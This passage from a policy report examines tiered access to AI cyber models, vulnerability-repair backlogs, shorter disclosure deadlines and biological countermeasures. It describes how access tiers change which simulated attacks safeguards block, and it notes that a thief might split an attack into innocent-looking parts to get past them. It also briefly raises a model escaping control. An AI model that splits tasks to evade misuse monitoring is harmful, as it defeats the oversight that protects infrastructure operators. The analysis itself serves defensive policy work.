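- **The access leaks.** Outsiders were using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.
- **Defenders can't turn access into repairs.** Ee and Kraprayoon compare this to China's zero-Covid policy, which held the virus back for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because too few vulnerable people had effective vaccines.
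- **The developer picks the wrong defenders.** A bank's early access does nothing for a water company that runs different software.
- **Too much happens at once.** Toner doubts that society could adapt to several new kinds of misuse within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval.

She also limits her argument to misuse by people. If the danger is that the model itself escapes control, giving it to more organisations doesn't obviously help.

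### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Mythos Preview.

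Partners could use it to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs without the source code, and stage attacks on their own systems. They agreed to share what they learned with one another "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After those ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits, which are the much larger sum, let an organisation find more flaws, but a volunteer project that is already behind on repairs may need money to pay people.

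On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including many organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were reportedly among them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

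The criterion of 100 million people makes sense when places are scarce, because a supplier that repairs one widely used program protects all its customers. But it favours large organisations, and Anthropic made the estimates itself. Anthropic also held no open competition for places. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations that wanted to join spent two months lobbying the company.

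### From chosen partners to verified users

OpenAI takes applications for its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February 2026. In April it added more levels of identity verification and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to refuse less security work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do towards checking who uses them, and reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals.

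By mid-year, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* listed three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with safeguards adjusted for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks such as penetration tests. OpenAI has since renamed the programme Daybreak and given it two tiers, Blue and Red.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began as a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable at hacking than Mythos. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged it with Glasswing. The merged programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Glasswing's members moved to the top tier and kept the models they were already using. Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 organisations in April, and now an independent bug hunter with an ordinary paid subscription can apply for it.

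Google at first restricted the tool instead of the user. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presented the model in July as a way to find and patch flaws. It ran only inside CodeMender, Google's automated repair system. A spokesperson quoted in The Hacker News' *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI* (2026) said this made it easy to allow defensive functions and disable other cyber activity. The drawback is that defenders can't use such a tool for tasks its designers didn't include, and Google was already planning to add simulated attacks.

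*Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the Fairwind Program for governments and trusted partners in September. Google went further by the end of that month, giving Fairwind members first access to its new general model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that members also got Gemini 4 Carbon first, in October.

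The table compares the programmes as they stood in late 2026. Its details come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and Business Today's *Google introduces Fairwind programme to strengthen cyber defence*.

| Programme and tier | Who qualifies | Checks on identity and purpose | What it unlocks | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations doing defensive work | Identity check and physical security key for individuals; review of the team and its plans for organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on the newest | Normal retention, unless the customer separately arranges for none |
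| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Further review; the strongest cyber model needs its own approval and a list of permitted network addresses | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus specialised cyber models | As above, with an extra safety system for the strongest cyber model if nothing is retained |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security staff, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Photo ID, or business registration as well for an organisation; description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real | Retention required so that Anthropic can monitor for misuse, with some exemptions |
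| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence such as certified testers or past reports; background checks; in-house teams confirm that each test is authorised | Penetration testing, writing exploits | As above |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, up to 25 users | In-depth review together with the US government | The fewest blocks, including tests of power grids and flight systems | As above |
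| Google, Fairwind | Governments, infrastructure operators and core technology platforms; over 650 partners | Internal security teams only, with multi-factor login | Google's cyber model and repair system; early access to new general models | – |

An experiment by Anthropic shows how much the tiers differ. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten simulated multistage attacks five times each at each access level, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34, so the 16 failures reflect the model's limits rather than its safeguards.

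No tier removes every restriction. Anthropic forbids even its most trusted users from mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and physical damage. Verification for cyber work also doesn't loosen Anthropic's safeguards on biology. OpenAI keeps some blocks under Daybreak Red.

Companies can check an applicant's identity much better than their purpose. A certified tester with a valid passport can still attack a system without permission. Anthropic asks in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it can't easily verify every approval. Records of what users ask the model to do therefore matter, because they may reveal that someone lied on the application.

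Even identity checks go wrong. After OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from the individual accounts affected, apologised, and asked those users to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind one, so it is hard for a legitimate researcher to correct a mistake.

### Who is left out

Volunteers maintain much of the open-source code that large companies rely on. Under Glasswing, they depended mostly on grants or on larger organisations to scan their projects. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Defense Access is now open to individual maintainers, and in August the company announced a further $35 million in credits for organisations that help them. This largely resolves the complaint that maintainers couldn't get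 the model, but it doesn't give them more time to use it.

Hospitals and utilities have a harder problem. Ee and Kraprayoon call them "trailing-edge organisations", which run critical systems but spend too little on security and can't compete with banks for skilled staff. They survived partly because there were too few human attackers to target them all, and cheap AI attacks may end that protection. A small hospital may have no one who could use Mythos safely or install its fixes without interrupting care.

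The entry rules make this worse, though for good reasons. From 15 December, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins and forbid long-lived access keys. An organisation that can't meet these requirements is more likely to need help, but also more likely to have its account stolen. Lowering the requirements for hospitals would therefore be a mistake, and it would be better to let someone else use the model on their behalf.

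Anthropic lets a security firm with separate approval use the model for a customer that has no access to it and receives only finished work reviewed by the firm's staff. OpenAI bars Daybreak users from serving outside customers and directs them to a separate partner programme. Google has committed $36 million to 35 American cyber clinics, which support more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities. That is less than $30,000 per institution, which might pay for a review of its defences but not for a permanent employee.

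Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to do much more. They suggest that national laboratories provide simulated control systems for testing new tools, and that engineers work inside hospitals and utilities until the tools are running. They cite an American health research programme that is spending over $40 million on automated repair for hospitals.

**Organisations outside the United States.** Britain's AISI received Mythos early, and OpenAI decided to give the European Commission access to its cyber model. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) noted in June that most other countries had access to neither model. Anthropic expanded access that month to include some foreign organisations, and its current programme is open to many more. But Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier, including those from foreign power companies.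 OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Since the export controls in June, any foreign partner also has to plan for losing access suddenly.

### Aspen Digital's five questions

In an article for Aspen Digital, four employees of the American telecommunications company Comcast propose rules for what they call "Responsible Advanced Access". Their model is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which replaced improvised and often hostile dealings between researchers and software makers with predictable procedures. They argue that a public policy should answer five questions. Comcast is itself the kind of infrastructure operator that would benefit from such a policy, but the questions are good ones whoever asks them. Applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, they give a mixed result:

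| Question | Anthropic's answer | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Detailed public criteria and a form for each tier | Good for the lower tiers; the top tier leaves more to judgement |
| What must participants do? | Secure their accounts, stay within authorised work, accept monitoring | Partial: the published requirements concentrate on security and permitted use, not on sharing lessons with others in the same industry |
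| How does access grow? | Three tiers, limits on users, target times of two days for Defense and two weeks for Red Team | Good, though Red Team reviews are running late |
| Who coordinates? | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Poor: no outside body checks that each critical sector is covered |
| Who sets the rules and penalties? | Anthropic, which can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" | Partial: the prohibited uses are clear, but the consequences and any appeal aren't |

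The original Glasswing would have done worse on eligibility in particular, because organisations outside it could only guess why Anthropic had chosen others. A rejected applicant can now at least compare its evidence with the published list and apply again after seven days.

Coordination is the most serious remaining weakness. One company can't know which software every power grid and telephone network uses, so it may give access to five partners in one industry and none in another. Aspen Digital points to existing bodies that could help, such as the councils through which American infrastructure sectors work with the government. Anthropic seems to accept part of the criticism, since it suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this kind of work.

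A programme could have good answers to all five questions and still fail hospitals, because a fair application process doesn't give them the staff to use the access they are granted. The Comcast employees recognise that early access costs money for operators that must repair flaws sooner and for developers that must supervise more users. They expect governments to help pay, as some have done for vulnerability disclosure.

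### Wider, narrower, or fairer

Some critics want far more defenders to have these models. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* argues for giving access to as many defenders as possible, "even if malicious actors also gain access along the way", because security has long benefited from openness. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* also argues that there is a better strategy than tiered access, since defence still depends on finding and patching flaws.

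The case for openness is strong for abilities that attackers can already get elsewhere, but weaker for new ones. A bug bounty exposes one flaw at a time, usually in private, whereas a model that can write exploits on request helps attackers exploit thousands of unpatched flaws.

Anthropic agreed on 2 June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, but said wide access had to wait because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had strong enough safeguards for a general release. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public, which suggests the lack of safeguards was less of an obstacle than Anthropic had made it sound.

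The argument for keeping access narrow is that each new partner adds an account that an outsider could misuse. If each partner had an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider use its account, the chance of at least one breach would be about 40% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. With thousands of users, a breach would be nearly certain. But the developer can close a stolen account, and access tiers limit what a thief can do with it. In Anthropic's experiment, a thief with a Defense account would have completed four of the 50 attacks, compared with 34 for a thief with a Red Team account. A patient thief might do better by dividing an attack into parts that look innocent. This favours broad access at the lowest tier and strict limits on the number of users above it, which is roughly the approach that Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted.

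Another complaint is that the companies favour their large customers and use the programmes as advertising. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that Glasswing's first members were mostly large American firms. Some of them compete with companies that had to wait. A security vendor with Mythos can offer its customers something that rivals without it can't, and a bank can repair its systems before other banks know what to look for. Partners that build their work around the model during the free period are also likely to pay for it afterwards.

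Restricted access also makes a company's claims hard to check, because few outsiders can test the model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that one researcher counted only 217 repaired vulnerabilities after seven months. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic says its own totals are probably too low because they come from a survey of a limited number of partners. The researcher and Anthropic could both be right, since partners often repair their own products without announcing it.

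The companies have reasonable answers on favouritism. Anthropic can say that it chose large suppliers because their repairs reach the most people, and that it has since opened the programme to individuals. OpenAI says that buying its products doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak, and that it wants the tools to be "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse". A commercial motive also doesn't make the defensive work less useful, because a repair still makes Microsoft's customers safer.

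Commercial interests make AI companies poor judges of who should get access first, because the organisations with the greatest need often have the least to spend. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, call the industry's programmes important but limited in scope, and ask the US government to set up its own. A federal programme could pay for access for hospitals and water systems that no AI company has a business reason to put first. It would also need published criteria, because officials can show favouritism too.

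## Finding and fixing software flaws with the model

A defender with access to a Mythos-class model soon has a long list of suspected flaws. People still do most of the work of checking them, fixing the real ones and getting the fixes onto users' computers, and since April 2026 they have fallen far behind the pace at which models find flaws.

### One flaw, from discovery to an updated computer

On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a serious flaw in curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Curl's code runs in an estimated 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, describes what happened in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and earlier blog posts.

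Curl keeps a record of each transfer in memory. If a malicious server broke off an upload in a particular way, curl deleted the record but kept a pointer to its location. Curl could then store data from the server there and read it as the old record. Since the record determines which code curl runs next, the server could make it run the attacker's code. An attack needed an upload of about the right size and detailed knowledge of the victim's system, and would usually just have crashed the program. The team therefore rated the flaw high, one step below critical.

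The team confirmed the flaw within hours and cut its release cycle from eight weeks to six. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the team planned to warn the distributors that package curl for operating systems before the details became public. Although the team was experienced and treated the flaw as an emergency, it needed 29 days to release the repaired version, which came out on 14 October with fixes for 21 lesser vulnerabilities.

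Curl's developers can't install the new version for anyone. Thousands of Windows applications include their own copy of curl's code, and only the company that built a copy can safely replace it. A large American power company once asked Stenberg's team to update an outdated copy on its machines, and the team had to refuse. The power company first had to work out which application had installed it.

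Tong reported this flaw straight to the maintainers. Anthropic's standard process has an outside security firm check the model's findings first:

| Step | Who does it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Find a possible flaw | The model | Very little |
| Reproduce it and judge its severity | One of six security firms, or occasionally Anthropic's staff | Too few skilled reviewers |
| Check for duplicates and existing fixes | The firms and Anthropic; maintainers catch some later | Several people and models find the same flaw |
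| Report it | The firms or Anthropic | Maintainers can absorb only so many reports |
| Write a patch | The maintainers, sometimes starting from a suggested one | Volunteers' time |
| Release it | The maintainers | Testing and release schedules |
| Install it | Distributors, makers of products that contain the software, and users | Slow updates and forgotten copies |

At first, Anthropic's own researchers validated each flaw and wrote the patches by hand. Anthropic focused on memory errors because they are relatively easy to confirm, often by checking whether the program crashes. It brought in outside researchers when the findings became too numerous.

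### The numbers in May and November

Anthropic publishes running totals for its scanning of open-source software, which exclude what Project Glasswing's partners find in their own products. The May totals below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the November totals come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
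|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by security firms | 1,900 (8.3% of those found) | 6,376 (16.8%) |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (90.9% of those reported) | 3,635 (71.5%) |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6.1% of those reported) | 629 (12.4%) |

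Some maintainers ask for unreviewed findings, so not all reported flaws have been confirmed. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had been sent unreviewed at maintainers' request, and some of them may be wrong.

The share of reports that led to a patch doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers patched about 530 flaws between the two dates, or 23 a week, while Anthropic's total of reported flaws rose by about 150 a week. At 23 a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. These rates are approximate because Anthropic removed some duplicates from its totals during this period.

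Backlogs also form before reports reach the maintainers. In November, the firms had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than they had reported, though some of those were duplicates. Roughly 28,000 possible flaws had not reached a reviewer or a maintainer.

Progress on the most serious flaws was somewhat better in May. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical, and reviewers had checked 1,752 of them. The reviewers confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the high or critical rating. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them (14.2%), more than twice the rate for flaws of all severities. This suggests that maintainers were fixing the worst flaws first.

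The much lower count of 217 fixes that Poireault reported comes from Anthropic's public ledger. It had 7,349 entries in November, equal to 19.4% of everything the models had found. Without 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries, 5,276 remain:

- 4,866 (92.2%) reported but not marked fixed;
- 193 (3.7%) not yet reported;
- 217 (4.1%) marked fixed.

Poireault gives the first of these shares as almost 13%, which roughly matches 4,866 out of all 37,966 findings. The same article puts the 217 fixes at less than 0.5% of that total, but the correct figure is 0.57%. Comparing fixes with all findings is misleading because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The share of reported flaws with a known patch, 12.4%, is a better measure of how well repair is keeping up.

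### What the critics get right

The count of 217 is from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities. VulnCheck noted that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September while the ledger gained only 15 fixes, and called the result "a staggering failure".

VulnCheck's count of fixes is almost certainly too low. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629, and the gap probably arises because the ledger omits a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends. VulnCheck has also traced 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes it found in the ledger. A CVE entry doesn't prove that a fix exists, but projects usually publish the two together. Even by Anthropic's higher figure, seven out of eight reported flaws have no known patch, so VulnCheck's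 main point still holds.

VulnCheck is less convincing about duplicates, which rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. It takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing flaws that are still in Anthropic's queue. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The company discovered that it had reported many of these to maintainers, a different problem that may have wasted their time. Outsiders do sometimes find and fix flaws first. In June, VulnCheck pointed to patches older than Anthropic's reports and to a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security company AISLE had already found and fixed.

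VulnCheck also argues that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, because attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. The number could be low because the flaws weren't very useful to attackers, or because the programme achieved its purpose of getting flaws repaired before attackers learned of them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. The ledger partly addresses the second complaint. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full details. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they haven't changed and that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash. Until then, outsiders can't judge whether the flaw is serious.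 Schneier also wrote that Mythos isn't better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but this is hard to establish without the unreleased data.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers had to respond, some maintainers had made repairs without announcing them, and the people who do this work were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to those reports because the 90 days have passed. Even if all 629 patches in November were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have no known patch after more than five months. The second reason still applies, though Anthropic searches for unannounced patches and includes those it finds. That leaves overload as the main explanation, and Anthropic admits that its reports add to it.

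### Real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities

Curl provides a useful check on the 94.2% confirmation rate. In early November, Anthropic sent its maintainers 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities, with no human review. VulnCheck published a partial tally when the maintainers had looked at only some of them. Stenberg has since given the team's verdict on all 45:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 (11%) |
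| Ordinary bug | 36 (80%) |
| Not a bug | 3 (7%) |
| Completely wrong | 1 (2%) |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, close to the rate that Anthropic's reviewers find. But only 11% identified what curl's team considers a vulnerability. Anthropic's confirmation rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so it is a much better measure of how often the model is right about the code than of how often its reports are worth a maintainer's time.

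Curl is a hard test because others had already searched it thoroughly. AISLE's tools alone have led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities. The curl team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and the model had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity. Results for serious findings look better. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers checked 97 high or critical findings in 48 projects. By Anthropic's account, 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid.

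Stenberg was unimpressed by Mythos Preview in May, when curl's team confirmed only one of its five findings. Sethi's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* quotes Stenberg calling the hype "primarily marketing". Anthropic then reported the September flaw, only the third that curl's team has rated high severity since 2021. A maintainer who ignored the reports because most are trivial would have missed it.

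### Why companies repair their own code faster

Results from companies that used the models on their own products are more encouraging than Anthropic's open-source totals. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning and repair tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale.

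These companies own the code and pay people to maintain it, so they can fix flaws without writing a report to persuade an outside maintainer or waiting for a volunteer to find time. They also know how their software is used, so they can quickly tell a dangerous flaw from a harmless one.

Some of the largest numbers, however, are counts of flaws found, with no indication of how many were fixed. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. CNA reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Mozilla's figure of 271 is better evidence that early access made software safer, because it counts flaws that were fixed.

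### Helping maintainers keep up

In October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's findings directly to software maintainers. A project's core maintainers apply, and can tell Anthropic what to test, which inputs an attacker might control and how the project rates severity. Anthropic scans the whole project once, then checks it periodically for new flaws and ones it missed. Each report explains how to reproduce the problem and sometimes includes a patch. Maintainers can pause the reports or leave the service.

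This removes the wait for a security firm but leaves maintainers to check the findings themselves, which is VulnCheck's objection. That seems acceptable for projects that volunteer and have the staff. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling", but said that Anthropic's were now as good as human reports and sometimes better. Anthropic intends the service only for teams that already keep up with their serious reports. Curl's team is a borderline case because it joined willingly but is considering leaving if the findings remain so minor.

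Maintainers have also acted to protect themselves. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Curl's team refused all vulnerability reports in July and came back rested, with no known harm to users. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read those reports before a fix is out, which Stenberg accepts as unavoidable, but he keeps high- and critical-severity flaws private.

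Funding is another remedy. According to TNW (2026), Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund has three purposes: patching current flaws in widely used projects, automating scanning and patching in ways that other projects can copy, and redesigning software to rule out whole classes of attack. Automation and redesign could save maintainers work for years. But like Glasswing's credits, the fund doesn't pay for maintainers' time.

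### Patches written by AI

If models can find flaws faster than people can repair them, the natural response is to have models write the repairs too. Google reported in October 2025 that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months. OpenAI's Codex Security is one of three AI tools that together led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl by May 2026, according to daily.dev, which doesn't give each tool's share. These numbers are small compared with the backlog. Claude Security's 2,100 patches in three weeks better indicate what is possible when the code's owner uses the tool.

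A patch has to stop the attack without breaking anything that users rely on. Automated tests can check part of this, but the maintainer has to judge the rest. Some of the patches that came with curl's 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often a developer had to study the report and write the fix. The report that was completely wrong recommended replacing correct code with code that contained the vulnerability it warned about, so a system that applied patches automatically could have made curl less safe.

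Human approval is therefore still necessary, and it limits how much time AI patching can save. The tools do help, because reading a good patch takes less time than writing one, but they would help more if the reports were shorter. Stenberg says AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive.

### Removing code that attackers don't need to reach

Defenders can also make flaws they haven't found yet harder to exploit by reducing a program's attack surface, the part of it that an attacker can reach. If a server runs complicated code before users log in, anyone on the internet can reach the flaws in that code. Moving the login check ahead of the code prevents people who can't log in from reaching any of its flaws, including ones that attackers are already secretly using.

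TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic used Claude to look for such exposure in 25 open-source projects totaling more than five million lines of code. Claude found 493 issues. All 11 projects that were meant to restrict features to logged-in users had code that people could reach without logging in.

In 94 cases, a combination of settings silently switched off a security control, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning*. In four projects, for example, an administrator could block a computer by name, but the block worked only if a separate setting let the server look up names. With that setting off, the server compared the blocked name with the computer's numerical address, found no match and let the computer in.

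The clearest example of needless exposure was in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. It contained about 4,500 lines of experimental code for a new type of digital signature. OpenSSH read a visitor's key before checking whether its type was allowed, so anyone who could connect could run the experimental code without logging in, even if the administrator had excluded that type.

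1. Anthropic reported the problem and supplied patches.
2. In version 10.5, the maintainers moved the check ahead of the code that reads the key.
3. Claude found two gaps in the repair. A visitor could lie about the type of key, or reach the signature code through a certificate.
4. In version 10.6, the maintainers put checks inside the code that reads the key, where it can see the real type.

Together, these changes cut the OpenSSH code that strangers can reach by about a fifth in a standard build. The risk may not have fallen by the same proportion, since flaws aren't spread evenly through a program. The gaps in version 10.5 also show the value of testing repairs as thoroughly as the original code.

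To avoid breaking things, Claude runs each project's tests on the old and new versions and requires identical results. It lets a person decide on any change that would affect a non-standard setup. Maintainers still have to review the changes, so this method adds to their work at first. It can save work later because one change deals with many possible flaws.

### Shorter deadlines for repair

Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, has done much to make 90 days the usual deadline. From 2021 it usually gave users another 30 days to install the patch. In 2025 it began a trial of announcing which product had a flaw within about a week of reporting it, without giving the details (Willis, 2025). In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines, within three days of each other.

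| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others |
| Extensions | None, except rarely for hardware | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress; more in exceptional cases |
| Extra time after a patch | None | Usually 30 days before full technical details |
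| Flaws already under attack | A separate Google policy applies | 7 days, possibly extended by another 7 |

Long deadlines made sense when a flaw was likely to stay secret. Both organisations now think that if one model can find a flaw, another soon will. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each week of independently discovering a particular flaw. Their chance of finding it within 13 weeks is about 12%. If better models raise the weekly chance to 5%, the 13-week chance rises to about 49%. Fixing the flaw in four weeks would cut that to about 19%.

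Project Zero gives two further reasons in Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Attackers can use a model to turn a patch into an exploit almost as soon as the patch is released, so keeping the details secret for another month achieves little. The team also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it has no time to negotiate over each one.

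Anthropic sets shorter deadlines for more serious flaws, whereas Project Zero sets the same deadline regardless of severity, because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. But severity does affect how much harm they can do with it. A maintainer who can't fix everything in 30 days should start with the worst flaws, and Anthropic's deadlines encourage this. But vendors told Project Zero that a harsh deadline might push them to fix the flaws it reports before more serious ones reported by others.

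A shorter deadline makes people safer only if it produces a faster repair. If the deadline passes without one, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker. Anthropic wrote in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, but that average can only include patched flaws, which at the time were 75 of 530. Curl's emergency repair in September would have met a 30-day deadline with one day to spare. The researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects maintainers to eventually "burn out and give up".

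In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys replies that the alternative is to let attackers set the deadline. This is persuasive for large software companies, which can hire people and have until 2028 to prepare, but it doesn't help a volunteer project that has no way to work faster.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* makes more allowance for volunteers. The company tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports, and includes a suggested patch when it has one. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company is giving maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that have already passed the 90-day limit. Unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner have no deadline.

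These allowances reduce the risk of publishing a flaw before it is fixed, but they can also leave the flaw in the software for longer. The 30 days begin only when Anthropic sends the report, and a flaw may wait months before that. During the wait, attackers with a similar model can find the flaw while the maintainers don't know it exists. The new deadlines don't shorten this wait, but more reviewers would, provided that maintainers also had paid time to act on the flaws those reviewers confirmed.

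## Countermeasures against biological misuse

If a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, people need vaccines, treatments or protective equipment, which take much longer to develop, manufacture and distribute than a software patch. A new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years to get from the choice of a biological target to US approval, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The first Covid-19 vaccines took only about 11 months, but they built on years of research into related viruses, and governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work.

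The damage formula used earlier for software, d × (1 − c), applies here if c is the share of people who are protected. That share can stay at zero for years, so a lead time of a few months, as in cybersecurity, would run out long before anyone was protected.

Confirming a finding is also harder in biology than in software. A researcher can prove that an exploit works by running it on an isolated computer, but proving that a newly designed pathogen works means making it. Publishing is riskier too, because instructions for making an untreatable pathogen could stay useful to attackers for decades, whereas details of a software flaw lose most of their value to them once users have installed the patch. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure assumes that publication will become safe within a few months, which may not be true in biology.

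An attacker can't carry out a biological attack entirely on a computer. They also have to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, and each of these steps gives defenders a chance to stop the attack.

### The 2024 proposal's biological scenario

The second hypothetical case in the 2024 proposal is an AI tool for designing viruses. Few of the designs from earlier versions worked in the laboratory, but the share that work has grown with each release. Academic researchers test the newest version before release and find that it could meaningfully speed up weapons development. Its designs may also look too unfamiliar for DNA suppliers to recognise as dangerous. Other developers could have a similar tool within 6 to 12 months.

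1. **Report.** The developer tells the government coordinator if the law requires it to. If the law doesn't, and the developer stays silent, the researchers can go to the coordinator themselves as whistleblowers.
2. **Triage.** The coordinator passes the report to a working group led by the defence or health department.
3. **Immediate response.** A government laboratory checks the finding by experiment, and health agencies work out which kinds of pathogen the tool could produce.
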